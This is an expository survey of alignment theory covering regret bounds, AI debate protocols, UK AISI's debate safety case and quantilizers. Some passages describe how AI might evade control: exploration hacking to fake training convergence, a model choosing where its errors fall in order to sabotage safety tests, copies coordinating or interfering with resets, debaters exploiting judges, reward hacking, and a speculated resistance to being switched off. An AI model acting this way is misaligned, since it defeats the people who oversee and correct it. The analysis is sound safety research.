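As the case of AIXI showed, an agent that is part of its world is unlikely to have a complete and correct model of that world among its hypotheses. The usual response is an *agnostic* guarantee, which assumes nothing about the environment and compares the learner with the best member of a reference class, as in the predictor example. Such guarantees are hard to get for agents whose actions affect their environment. Kosoy and her collaborators have therefore developed infra-Bayesianism, in which a hypothesis can make predictions about only some parts of the environment.

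Formally, a hypothesis assigns to each action a *credal set*, a closed convex set of probability distributions, instead of a single distribution. An adversary may choose any distribution in the set, and may choose differently each time. Let V* be the largest expected reward per round that someone who knew the true credal sets could guarantee against this adversary. Regret over T rounds is then

R(T) = T·V* − (expected total reward).

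Kosoy illustrates this with traffic lights. Residents of one district make a fixed average number of leisure trips, but the split between the beach and the cinema depends on the weather, the films showing and the lights. A hypothesis specifies the average number of trips but not the split. The learner has to find settings for the lights that work nearly as well as possible for the worst split. It does not have to exploit a favourable one, so if everybody goes to the cinema every day, the learner can have no regret and still waste a lot of the residents' time.

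Her theorem covers an infinite class of hypotheses, each consisting of linear equations for the average outcome. The number of hypotheses gives way to dimensions. If the hypotheses form a d-dimensional family and each imposes k equations, the regret is at most of the order of

(R/S)·d²·k^(5/6)·√T,

up to logarithmic factors and a term that hardly grows with T. R is the largest norm of any hypothesis. S, which is at most 1, describes the angle at which the set of solutions to the equations meets the boundary of the possible outcomes.

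A line and a circle of radius 1 show why the angle matters. When the line is tangent to the circle, it meets the disc at exactly one point. If the learner misjudges the line's position by 0.0001, it may believe that any point on a chord of length 0.028 is possible, and that length is 280 times the original error. Kosoy proves that some dependence on S is unavoidable. In one family of problems, where S shrinks in proportion to 1/T, every learner has regret of at least the order of T^((D−3)/(D−1)), where D is the dimension of the arms. For D = 21 that is T^0.9. In the limit, the equations in this family turn into inequalities, so a hypothesis such as "the average is at least this much" can be far harder to learn than one that fixes the average. Dependence on R is also unavoidable.

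When the possible outcomes form a simplex, as probabilities over a finite list of events do, a second version of the theorem gives all its constants explicitly. Neither version limits how much computation is needed.

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, extend partial hypotheses to a wider range of problems, including reinforcement learning with a finite table of states. They measure a class of hypotheses by how much reward the learner could be losing under models that its data can barely distinguish from its current estimate. They do not address computational efficiency either. Kosoy's paper on ambiguous online learning applies partial hypotheses to prediction, where a hypothesis may allow several labels for the same case.

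### An efficient learner, with numbers

The first result with an efficient algorithm came in October 2026, in Kosoy and Pathak's *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*. It covers the case where both the arms and the outcomes form balls, and the average outcome satisfies unknown linear equations. The learner runs in polynomial time and has regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. No learner can improve the exponent, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case and require regret of order √T.

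A simpler version of the learner keeps an ellipsoid that represents what it has learned about the equations. It picks the arm with the best worst case among the outcomes inside the ellipsoid, plays that arm n times, and checks whether the average outcome also lies inside. If so, the arm did about as well as expected, and the n rounds add at most about √n to the regret. If not, the learner enlarges the ellipsoid. Each enlargement at least doubles a determinant that measures the ellipsoid's size, so the number of enlargements grows only as the logarithm of n. The total regret is about n·ln n + T/√n, and setting n = T^(2/3) gives a bound of order T^(2/3), up to a logarithmic factor.

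The √T version checks the average after every round and ends the block once the evidence is strong enough. It also considers outcomes outside the ellipsoid, with a penalty of size λ for distance. According to the paper's disclosure, the researchers proved the T^(2/3) bound mostly by themselves, and GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, improved it to √T when given their accumulated notes.

Both theorems state their constants, so anyone can calculate the bounds. The simplest interesting case is an ordinary linear bandit whose arms are the points of a disc of radius 1. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the average reward depends linearly on the arm. Here S takes its best value, 1. The figures below come from applying the bounds to this case and do not appear in the papers. The last row uses an older theorem by Varsha Dani, Thomas Hayes and Sham Kakade, which applies only to ordinary linear bandits.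 Kosoy quotes this theorem with its constants.

| Guarantee | Rounds until it is no longer vacuous | Rounds until average regret is at most 5 percent of the reward range |
|---|---|---|
| T^(2/3) learner | 400 million | 10 trillion |
| √T learner, with λ = √T as in the theorem | 25 billion | 28 trillion |
| √T learner, with λ chosen to minimise the bound | 77 million | 80 billion |
| Dani, Hayes and Kakade | 14 million | 16 billion |

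The learner with the better exponent has the worse guarantee until about 260 trillion rounds because of how λ is chosen. The bound has the form 4λ·(J + 1) + K·T/λ, where J and K grow only logarithmically with T. Setting λ = √T gives the right exponent, but K is in the hundreds of thousands while J is in the hundreds, so the second term is much larger than the first. A λ some 20 to 25 times larger balances the two terms and makes the bound informative more than 300 times sooner. The learner has all the information needed to calculate this value. Kosoy and Pathak were interested in the exponent, which is the same for either choice.

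These figures are upper limits on the number of rounds the learner needs, and it may do well far earlier. The older theorem rules out the worst possible performance on a problem with two unknown numbers only after 14 million rounds, which suggests how much of the remaining requirement comes from the proof.

### How much "efficient" promises

Kosoy and Pathak define an efficient learner as one whose running time is polynomial in T and in the length of the problem's description, and whose regret is at most T^(1−α) times a polynomial in that length, for some fixed α above zero. They explain in a footnote that it isn't enough for the average regret to tend to zero, because any exponential-time learner can be converted into a polynomial-time one that still succeeds in the limit, by postponing its calculations until enough data have arrived that their running time is polynomial in T.

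For example, suppose a learner needs 2^n steps to process n observations and then has an average regret of 1/√n. The postponed version processes only 20 observations in its first million rounds, since 2^20 is about a million. It needs 400 observations to reach an average regret of 0.05, which takes about 2^400 rounds, or 10^120. It runs in polynomial time and its average regret vanishes, so it would count as efficient under a definition that required only those two properties.

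Requiring T^(1−α) excludes this trick but still allows some useless bounds. If α is 0.01 and the polynomial factor is 1, the bound on average regret falls to 0.05 only after 20^100 rounds, about 10^130. For linear robust bandits α is close to 1/2, so the rate is good. To choose an arm, the learner solves an optimisation problem with a method by Daniel Bienstock that takes polynomial time when the number of constraints is fixed. The number here is fixed at six, so this step takes polynomial time, but the theorem does not give the degree of the polynomial.

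Small changes to the problem make it NP-hard, so it has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP. One such change is to let the outcomes form a simplex instead of a ball, which is the case where Kosoy had worked out all the constants for the regret. Another is to let the arms form a general polytope. In these cases planning is hard, because even someone who knows the true hypothesis cannot efficiently find the best arm. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem where planning is easy but learning is still hard.

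### Why regret bounds

A regret bound has to hold throughout a class of environments. A critic of the agenda doubted that this was necessary, arguing that one could instead build something like AIXI, with a well-chosen prior, and require only that it maximise expected reward under that prior. Kosoy answered that if one gave up on regret bounds, the natural replacement would be *asymptotic Bayes-optimality*, which requires an agent's expected reward under its prior to approach the best possible as its horizon grows, but she thought this would be the wrong approach.

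One of her reasons is computational. For some learnable classes, such as small Markov decision processes without traps, simple algorithms approach Bayes-optimality with a feasible amount of computation. She suspects, but has not proved, that this is impossible in general, so dropping learnability might not make the problem easier.

Her other reasons concern what a theory of intelligence should explain. Animals that learn outcompete animals that run on instinct, and evolution produced general intelligence in a fairly narrow range of environments. Both facts are easier to understand if intelligence works in most environments than if it works only on average under some prior. Bayes-optimality also permits what she calls Bayesian paranoia, which is how AIXI behaves under a dogmatic prior. Her example is an agent that never raises its left arm because it thinks doing so will plausibly send it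 to hell. A regret bound rules out such an agent in any environment where raising the arm is worth a lot.

The critic replied that an animal's good prior is no coincidence, because natural selection favors the priors that work among many variants. That explains why animals have a suitable prior, but not why a simple prior that suits our universe exists.

Kosoy thinks that a degree of optimism is part of rationality. Early experimenters with electricity did not know enough physics to be sure that they wouldn't destroy the world, and they had few other ways to make progress. She adds that this is no reason to ignore such risks. Cohen, Catt and Hutter's theorem about curious agents shows how optimism can end badly when an environment contains traps. The delegative agent avoids this by leaving the dangerous part of exploration to the adviser, so its guarantee depends on the adviser's judgement.

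### The missing prior

None of the algorithms above resembles the neural networks that companies train. Kosoy argues that any reinforcement learning algorithm worthy of the name must have Bayesian regret that vanishes in the limit relative to some natural prior. She believes that deep reinforcement learning has this property, but that researchers don't yet know how to describe the prior and the rate. As a possible starting point, she cites a result by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and colleagues, which shows that a three-layer network can be trained to learn anything that a similar network with sufficiently smooth components can express.

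This is a reasonable conjecture to work on, but it guarantees very little because "natural" is undefined. Any policy has zero regret relative to a prior that puts all its weight on a world that punishes every deviation from that policy, like the world behind the dogmatic prior. Everyone would call such a prior unnatural, but nobody has a convincing criterion for which priors are natural, just as nobody has one for universal machines.

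Another critic, who otherwise admires the work, argues that Kosoy's theorems leave out the dangerous part, which is the invention of new concepts. The algorithms in the theorems update probabilities on a list of hypotheses and have no aims of their own. The critic doubts that such a process can invent concepts as people do. A system that can would have to learn, by trial and reward, which ideas to pursue. It might then acquire goals that differ from its designers' and resist being switched off because that would interrupt its work. On this view, constructing a good prior is almost as hard as the whole problem of alignment.

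The part about invention is a guess about future systems, but the consequence for proofs doesn't depend on it. If some algorithms in a class develop aims that lower their score, then no regret bound that rules out such scores can hold for the whole class. A correct theorem would need an assumption that excludes those algorithms, and its proof would have to address the failures that the regret approach was supposed to cover without separate treatment. Kosoy could accept this and still hold that the bound is the right target, since it would at least show which assumption is missing.

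In the delegative theorem, the designers write down the N hypotheses, and anyone who found C could calculate how long the agent needs. Nobody has such a list for a trained network, so nobody knows how large N is or whether the list would include the true hypothesis.

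## Debate: guarantees that are polynomial in the size of the problem

Debate does not need a list of hypotheses, because its theorems are about the game used to train a network. Two AI systems argue about the answer to a question, a human judge decides who is right, and training rewards the winner. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way to supervise systems whose work is too complex for people to check directly. Researchers try to prove that an honest debater can win without far more computation than a dishonest one.

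Most of these theorems limit the computation to a polynomial in n, the length of the question in bits. Such a bound is finite, but whether the debate is practical to run depends on the polynomial's exponent and constants.

### An honest debater with unlimited time

In the 2018 version, the debaters take turns making short statements, and the judge sees only one line of argument. A game of Go also follows only one path through the tree of possible moves, but a game between strong players is evidence of which moves were best. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to polynomial time can get the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

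To play perfectly, the honest debater has to know at every turn which statement wins against all possible replies, and the direct way to find out is to search the tree of possible debates. A debate of 20 statements with ten options for each has 10^20 possible sequences. The 2018 theorem therefore assumes an honest debater who can do an exponential amount of computation.

### Pointing to one wrong step

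Doubly-efficient debate, which Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published in 2024, limits the honest debater to a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent who can take exponentially many. It applies to a narrower class of problems. A basic technique in this line of work is cross-examination. One debater, Alice, writes out an entire calculation, and the other, Bob, points to a step he says is wrong. The judge checks only that step.

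Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how little the judge has to read. Suppose the calculation is a circuit of AND and OR gates, and Alice states the output of every gate. Bob's message names one gate, which takes log₂(size) bits. The judge reads that message, Alice's output for the gate and its two inputs, so the total is

log₂(size) + 3 bits.

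For a circuit of 2^40 gates, about a trillion, the bound is 43 bits. The constant is explicit, and small additive constants matter a great deal here. If someone proved that a problem in NP required the judge to read log₂(n) + 6 bits, its circuits would need at least 8n gates. The best lower bound anyone has proved for an explicit problem is about 5n.

The 43 bits measure only the judge's work. Alice still has to write a trillion values and Bob has to check them, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues put no limit on what the debaters can compute. If the full argument for an answer has n^c steps, the debaters in doubly-efficient debate also need about n^c steps. For a question of a million bits and c = 4, that is 10^24 steps.

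### Obfuscated arguments

Recursive debate is meant to avoid writing out the full argument. Alice splits her claim into q subclaims, Bob disputes one of them, Alice splits that one, and after d rounds the judge decides a claim small enough to check. In 2020 Beth Barnes described how a dishonest debater can win this game with an *obfuscated argument*, which contains a flaw neither debater can find.

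Suppose Alice claims that a 2,048-bit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Bob can run a fast test that shows the number is composite. Alice divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. One of these claims is false, but finding it means factoring the number, and nobody knows a feasible way to do that. Bob has to guess which interval contains a factor, and his chance of guessing right in every round is less than 2^(−1000). Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, compare this to reviewing code that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but even its author may not know where they are.

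### The prover and the estimator

Brown-Cohen and Irving's post introduces prover-estimator debate, in which Bob only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true. He no longer has to find the flaw.

1. Alice, the prover, breaks the current claim into q subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability, which may depend on whether the earlier ones are true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
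4. That subclaim becomes the current claim, and the process repeats. In the last round the human judge decides the claim directly.

In each round, a check compares Bob's new probabilities with the one he gave earlier for the claim they support. If they are inconsistent in the direction Alice predicted, she gains and Bob loses the same amount, but she loses if the inconsistency is in the other direction. In the last round, the check uses the judge's decision instead. The stakes rise by a large factor each round.

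If Alice is honest and Bob is not, either Bob eventually switches to accurate probabilities, which contradict his earlier ones, or the judge contradicts him at the end. Alice has predicted the direction of the error, so she wins that round, and its stakes exceed the total she could have lost in earlier rounds.

Suppose Alice presents an obfuscated argument with 100 subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each subclaim a 99 percent probability of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is almost certainly true, so his estimate is off by only one percentage point and she gains very little. The proof generalises this example by showing that Bob can always choose probabilities that Alice, with the computation available to her, cannot tell apart from the truth, so she gains almost nothing on average by lying.

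### Stability

The honest debater's guarantee requires a *stable* argument. A way of splitting a claim is (ε, ρ)-stable if changing the probability of every subclaim by less than ε changes the probability of the main claim by less than ρε. The main theorem sets ρ to 1/2, so errors must at least halve at each level.

For example, suppose Bob assigns each of five true subclaims a probability of 90 percent instead of 100. If the main claim needs only a majority of them to be true, its probability falls by 0.9 percentage points. If it needs all five, its probability falls by 41 points. In the second case, slight errors on the subclaims could add up to a large error on the main claim, yet Bob's penalty from the checks would be small.

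Brown-Cohen and Irving emphasise that stability is necessary for usefulness but not for safety. Without stability, an honest Alice may be unable to earn her reward, but a dishonest Alice cannot earn it either. They also prove that stable arguments exist whenever each question for the human judge has enough independent pieces of evidence, because a majority vote over the evidence corrects errors. However, the judge may be unable to tell whether the pieces are independent.

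### What the theorem costs

Suppose again that the full argument has n^c steps. The theorem uses a depth of d = log n / log(8/ε) − 1 and a width q of the order of c·(8/ε)^c. It has two parts:

- If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and has a stable way of splitting the claims, she can secure an expected payoff of at least (1 − ε)/n, whatever Bob does. This holds for all but a small fraction of questions.
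- Whatever strategy Alice uses, some strategy for Bob limits her expected payoff to her fraction of correct answers divided by n, plus an error η.

If η is about ε/n and Bob finds the best reply to Alice's strategy, Alice does best by answering more than a fraction 1 − 4ε of the questions correctly. This guarantee is finite and becomes vacuous when ε reaches 1/4.

The cost is the number of times Bob has to evaluate a function as complex as Alice herself. For one debate it is of the order of

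q · 2^(2q) · n · d³ / η².

The theorem does not specify the leading constant, so the table assumes it is 1. The table also assumes ε = 0.1, which guarantees only 60 percent accuracy, and a question of 80^4 bits (about 5 megabytes), for which d is 3. The table's figures come from applying the formula and are not in the published work.

| Factor | Where it comes from | Ten subclaims per claim | Theorem's width for c = 4 |
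|---|---|---|---|
| q | Checks that involve every subclaim | 10 | 1.6·10^8 |
| 2^(2q) | A probability for each combination of answers | 10^6 | about 10^(99,000,000) |
| n | Reading the question | 4.1·10^7 | 4.1·10^7 |
| d³ | Number of rounds, and sharing the error η among them | 27 | 27 |
| 1/η² | Precision of Bob's probabilities | 1.7·10^17 | 1.7·10^17 |
| Total | | 2·10^33 | about 10^(99,000,000) |
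| Size of the full argument | | 1,000 | 3·10^30 |

With ten subclaims per claim, the judge could look at all thousand endpoints of the tree, but the protocol is meant for much larger trees. If Bob picked subclaims at random, training would need about as many debates as the tree has endpoints to catch a single flaw. Prover-estimator debate gives a usable training signal after about n debates, here 41 million, so it needs fewer debates only if the tree has more than n endpoints. This requires q to be greater than 8/ε, and since ε must be below 1/4, q must be more than 32. Any debate large enough to benefit from the theorem therefore has a bound on Bob's computation that includes a factor, 2^(2q), larger than 10^19.

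In *Computational Complexity Theory*, part of a research agenda, the UK government's AI Security Institute asks whether anyone can remove one of the factors or show that the bound is tight. It traces the exponential factor to the definition of stability, in which each probability depends on the answers to earlier subclaims, and asks whether a better definition exists. Removing 2^(2q) would reduce the total in the last column to 3·10^34, which is still 10,000 times the length of the full argument. For c = 4, the bound would drop below that length only once questions reached about three trillion bits, so the 1/η² factor would be the next obstacle.

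The polynomial bound also doesn't include the time to find Bob's strategy. The proof constructs the strategy by gradient descent, and each step uses the true answers, which nobody could compute in a feasible time. This proves that a good estimator of limited size exists, but not that training will find it. UK AISI suspects that an exponential-time construction is unavoidable in general, and asks for natural assumptions that would allow a polynomial-time one.

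In the proof, stability requires independent pieces of evidence for each human judgement, and the number required grows exponentially with the depth of the debate. With the values from the last column, the formula gives about 760,000 pieces. Fewer might be enough, but they would still have to be independent, and UK AISI warns that human biases are highly correlated across judges and over time.

### How much the theorem settles

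In reply to Brown-Cohen and Irving's announcement, Barnes wrote that the technical work impressed her but should not substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive methods. Her original problem was to distinguish a class of honest arguments from obfuscated ones, so that people could trust the honest ones. People could always refuse to trust any argument that might be obfuscated. She does not think the new protocol solves the examples in her original post.

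She also considers stability a strong requirement because it excludes any argument in which errors accumulate, including a mathematical proof in which every step must be right. She still hopes that obfuscated arguments may be rare in practice, or that a better protocol may identify the cases where the debaters understand an argument well enough to know which part contains the flaw.

Irving agreed with her assessment. Jacob Pfau, a colleague of his at UK AISI, asked why the result should not count as a significant update for most people who knew about the problem. The theorem supports Barnes, because the part that lets an honest debater win assumes stability. For unstable questions, the theorem guarantees that a debater gains nothing by lying, but not that the debate produces an answer.

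Another commenter asked what happens when Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving answered that the theory assumes debaters of similar ability with access to the same heuristics. If Alice is a much stronger model, she may make arguments that Bob cannot counter.

### A protocol with a practical cost

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) avoids the exponential factor with a different protocol for the same class of problems. Alice states whether each subclaim is true or false. Bob then either shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or picks a subclaim on which to continue the debate.

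In their example, a claim is true if most of the 99 papers in a field are correct and support it. Suppose Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 really do, so at least 17 of her 66 are wrong, and Bob has a more than one in four chance of finding one by checking a paper at random. If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single error could reverse the result, and Bob might have to check all 50. The protocol lets him reject that argument as too sensitive to errors.

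Li and colleagues measure sensitivity with a number from query complexity called fractional block sensitivity, or S. Solving a linear program gives both S and the probabilities with which Bob should pick subclaims. If the main claim is false, he picks a false subclaim with probability at least 1/S. For a two-thirds majority, S is 4. The chance that he picks a false subclaim in every one of d rounds is at least S^(−d), and repeating the debate can make the chance of missing the error arbitrarily small.

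With S = 4, three rounds and 99 subclaims per claim, Bob succeeds with probability at least 1/64 in each run. About 880 runs reduce the chance that a false claim survives to one in a million. Each run ends with one human judgement, so this takes about 880 judgements, compared with 970,299 endpoints in the full tree. With ten rounds, reaching the same one-in-a-million chance takes about 14.5 million runs, which is a lot of human judgement but far fewer than the tree's 9·10^19 endpoints.

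The new guarantee holds for every question, not just on average over questions as in the prover-estimator theorem. Bob's strategy also no longer depends on Alice's. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol that learns about human judgement only by asking questions can do much better, because finding the flaw takes at least on the order of S^d queries. Further progress therefore requires assumptions about how human judgements relate to each other.

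Barnes's objection to stability still applies. If 1,000 steps must all be right, an argument that presents them together has S = 1,000. Splitting them ten ways in each of three rounds reduces S to 10, but S^d is still 1,000, so this saves nothing over checking every step.

*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) removes the opponent for calculations that tolerate some wrong human judgements. If a calculation still gives the right result when 1 percent of the judgements are wrong, the judge needs on the order of 100 judgements to catch a dishonest prover at least half the time. Twenty repetitions reduce the prover's chance of escaping detection to one in a million. The method requires a circuit for the calculation and a prover that cannot break the method's cryptography.

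### What UK AISI means by an asymptotic guarantee

The alignment team at UK AISI made "asymptotic guarantees" a main goal in its May 2025 research agenda. The term refers to proofs that a training process with enough resources, such as good human data, training time and network capacity, will produce a system that meets some specification. The team's initial specification is honesty, because many routes to large-scale harm depend on deception.

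According to the agenda, UK AISI chose this kind of proof because experiments on current models alone may be too weak as evidence about much more capable ones, and full formal verification may be too hard to achieve. It therefore wants to combine the proofs with evidence that training converges and with tests of the model's behaviour and internals.

Such a proof is a limit guarantee, so developers have to rely on evidence of convergence to tell when the resources are enough. That evidence could be misleading, because a model might avoid trying some high-reward strategies so that training never reinforces them, which the researchers call *exploration hacking*. Its reward would then level off as if training had converged, and nobody yet has a reliable way to rule this out.

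### Failures that a model can choose

Even if training converges, UK AISI expects theorems from learning theory to guarantee only a success rate of 1 − ε. This is a finite bound, but its implications for safety depend on where the failures occur. Learning theory usually treats failures as random draws from the data, whereas a sufficiently capable model might be able to choose where it fails.

Suppose a system gives a million answers with an error rate of 0.1 percent, so 1,000 are wrong. Ten of the answers concern a safety test, and sabotage succeeds only if all ten are wrong. If errors are random and independent, the probability that all ten are wrong is 10^(−30). If the model can choose which answers to get wrong, it can include all ten among its 1,000 errors. An audit of 1,000 randomly selected answers would find about one error in either case.

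The error rate alone can rule out the chosen case only if it guarantees fewer than ten errors in total, which means a rate below one in 100,000. The prover-estimator theorem guarantees an error rate of 4ε, so ε would have to be below 2.5·10^(−6). The factor 8/ε would then exceed three million, and even a debate with d = 1 would need a question of more than 10^13 bits. If one wrong answer were enough for sabotage, the error rate would have to be below one in a million.

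The protocol of Li and colleagues changes this calculation because its remaining errors come from Bob's random choices, which Alice doesn't control. She can choose which questions to lie about, but after 880 independent runs each lie has at most a one-in-a-million chance of surviving. Ten particular lies would all survive with probability at most 10^(−60). These bounds assume that Bob follows the prescribed strategy and that the human judgements are right. If people are reliably wrong about some kind of question, Alice can steer the debate towards it and again choose where the protocol fails. Irving has suggested assuming that people are wrong on an unknown fraction of questions, and designing protocols that report uncertainty whenever errors on such a fraction could reverse the answer.

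### The debate safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in a sealed data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The operators then reset the data centre. The developer has to defend four claims:

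1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game well.
2. A system that plays the game well is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate below ε.
4. A system with error rate ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

The fourth claim deals with failures that the model can choose. Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error has the worst possible effect, as if the system were a fully competent adversary. They define Z as the number of bad actions that sabotage would require. If the agent takes 20,000 actions in a session and ε is 0.1 percent, it makes about 20 errors, so Z must be comfortably above 20. Having a separate model check the finished paper in repeated debates is meant to raise Z. Resetting the data centre is meant to stop errors from accumulating, since 50 sessions would contain about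 1,000 of them. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the agent might interfere with the reset, or that separate copies might coordinate without communicating because they are the same system.

They also give a version of the argument as a regret bound. Let L be the largest loss that a single decision can cause, k the number of decisions between training updates, and T the total number of decisions. The regret compared with an aligned system is of the order of

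L·k·√T + L·ε·T.

With the hidden constant set to 1, updates every 100 decisions and ε = 0.001, this bound is vacuous for the first 10,000 decisions. At a million decisions, it is about a tenth of the worst possible loss. The second term overtakes the first at 10 billion decisions, and after that more training time hardly improves the average. The bound is useful only if L is small, which is why Buhl and colleagues limit the case to low-stakes settings. They write that the third and fourth claims both fail where a few errors can do great harm.

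They do not think anyone can yet make a strong safety argument along these lines. For the first claim, they have only weak evidence that ordinary training can reach the equilibrium in a realistic time. The number of steps may have "bad constants or exponents", for example because a model could need very large trees to turn its intuitive knowledge into explicit arguments.

### Experiments in 2026

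Recent training experiments have had mixed results. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) finds that models trained by debate earn reward in unintended ways less often than models trained by ordinary reinforcement learning from AI feedback. It lists making the judge harder to exploit as future work. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also reports a benefit. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites another experiment, in which training against a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

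In that last paper's comparison of human and AI judges, people corrected their mistaken judgements after reading a debate, but weaker AI models did not. This matters for the safety case, where Buhl and colleagues use a model to simulate human judgement because asking people to judge every training debate would be too expensive. They have to assume that the model makes no large systematic errors. A developer who used one of the weaker models as the judge could not rely on evidence from human judges to show that the training reward was accurate.

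## Quantilizers and agreement theorems: alignment results with explicit bounds

The debate theorems leave their leading constants unspecified, but the bound for a *quantilizer* has only one constant, which the designer chooses. Jessica Taylor introduced quantilizers in a 2016 workshop paper at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as an alternative to agents that seek the best possible action. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to make money on the stock market. Such an agent may crash the market in the process, because its goal includes no penalty for a crash.

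### Sampling from the best fraction

A quantilizer has a utility function, a fraction q, and a trusted distribution γ over actions, such as the probability that a person would take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and keeps the best ones, up to a total probability of q under γ. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to γ. With q = 1 it imitates the person, and as q shrinks it comes closer to maximising utility.

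Let c(a) ≥ 0 be the harm that action a does, which the agent need not know. The actions it keeps have a total probability of q under γ, so to make their probabilities add up to 1, it divides each by q. It never picks the others. The probability Q(a) that it picks action a is therefore at most γ(a)/q, and

Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ γ(a)·c(a).

A q-quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. The bound holds from the first action, for every harm function and every utility function.

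Suppose a trusted person has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe with each action, and q is 0.001. The quantilizer's chance is then at most one in a million per action. Over a million actions, the expected number of catastrophes could be as high as 1, compared with 0.001 for the person. To keep this upper bound at or below 0.01, a designer would have to set q to at least 0.1.

An agent that draws 1,000 actions from γ and takes the best gets the same guarantee without ranking every action. The chance that a particular action is among the 1,000 draws is at most 1,000 times its probability under γ, so the factor is again 1,000.

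Taylor also proved that no other method gets more expected utility with the same guarantee. If an agent picked some action a with a probability above γ(a)/q, and that action were the only harmful one, the expected harm would exceed the limit. An agent that doesn't know which actions are harmful must therefore keep the probability of every action at or below γ(a)/q. It gets the most expected utility by giving the best actions this maximum probability until the total reaches 1, which is what a quantilizer does.

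### Limited optimisation and a trusted baseline

Choosing the best of 1,000 options is weak optimisation. It can find a better plan than a person usually would, but not one that a person would think of only once in a billion attempts. One critic calls quantilization a failure because a quantilizer is roughly equivalent to a perfect optimiser that must specify its plan in log₂(1/q) bits, here about ten. MIRI's researchers had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its inputs and outputs, and were not satisfied with that approach.

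The bound is also only as accurate as the estimate of the baseline's risk. It would take about three billion harmless actions, or 95 years at one action a second, to show with 95 percent confidence that a person's chance of causing a catastrophe is below one in a billion per action. If the true chance is 100 times higher than the designer thinks, the bound is 100 times higher too. A model trained to imitate the person might also give a disastrous action more probability than the person does, and the quantilizer could multiply that higher probability by 1,000.

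How far to optimise depends on the baseline harm. The forum post *when to use quantilization* defines the value of an action as its utility minus its harm. If the trusted distribution has an expected harm of k, a quantilizer's guaranteed value is its expected utility minus k/q. Suppose that utilities under γ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that the best fraction q has an average of 1 − q/2. The guarantee is then

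1 − q/2 − k/q,

which is highest at q = √(2k). For k = 0.02, the best q is 0.2, with a guaranteed value of 0.8. Imitation guarantees only 0.48. At q = 0.001 the guarantee falls to about −19, because the bound has to allow for all the harm being among the top-ranked actions.

This calculation assumes that an action's unlisted effects can only be harmful. The same post points out that if these effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only exact imitation has a guarantee. Ordinary human actions may have large unforeseen effects, both good and bad, that cancel out on average. A quantilizer could then keep most of the harm and lose the benefits that offset it.

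The figure of one catastrophe in a million actions also depends on harm adding up from one action to the next. Suppose an AI system buys or sells one share every minute, and the trusted distribution is a coin toss. Another computer records the choices as zeros and ones, and after a million minutes it runs the record as a program. With q = 0.5, the AI at most doubles the probability of each choice. But it can make a particular sequence of a million choices 2^1,000,000 times as likely as coin tosses would, and that sequence might be a dangerous program. In general, if the harm depends on how m separate decisions combine, the bound is (1/q)^m times the baseline.

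The designer can avoid this by applying the quantilizer only once, to a plan for the whole million actions. If the person's total expected harm is 0.001 and q is 0.001, the limit is again 1, and it now covers harm from combinations of actions. But the agent chooses the best of about 1,000 plans once for its whole lifetime, instead of the best of 1,000 options each time it acts.

A contributor to the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, wrote in reply to a reader that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. The theorem covers an agent that samples as prescribed, and no result shows that training would produce such an agent.

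### Agreement after a bounded number of messages

Agreement theorems can be used to study how long people and AI systems would have to talk before they judged outcomes alike. In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that if two Bayesian reasoners have the same prior and their estimates of some quantity are common knowledge, then the estimates are equal. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. The theorem doesn't bound how long they must talk to reach agreement.

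Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), supplied a limit. Alice and Bob have the same prior but different evidence, and take turns announcing their current expectation of a quantity between 0 and 1. They agree to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, after at most

1/(δε²)

messages. To agree within 0.25 with probability 0.75 takes at most 64 messages, and to agree within 0.1 with probability 0.9 at most 1,000. The amount of evidence they hold does not appear in the formula. Aaronson had expected the opposite, that honest people might disagree because a full exchange would take too long.

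The proof tracks the square of the latest listener's expectation, averaged over all the situations the prior allows. When Alice makes an announcement, Bob combines it with his own evidence. The average square of his new expectation exceeds that of hers by exactly the average squared difference between the two expectations. If the two still differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, the average square rises by more than δε². It cannot exceed 1, so this happens fewer than 1/(δε²) times.

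This is a mistake bound, so the disagreements may come late. Aaronson notes that there may be cases where the agents nearly agree for a long time and then disagree violently.

An exact expectation may have infinitely many digits, so Aaronson also gave a version with two-bit messages that mean "high", "medium" or "low". This version needs at most 3,072/(δε²) messages, though he did not try to optimise the constant. For agreement within 0.25 with probability 0.75, the limit rises from 64 messages to 196,608.

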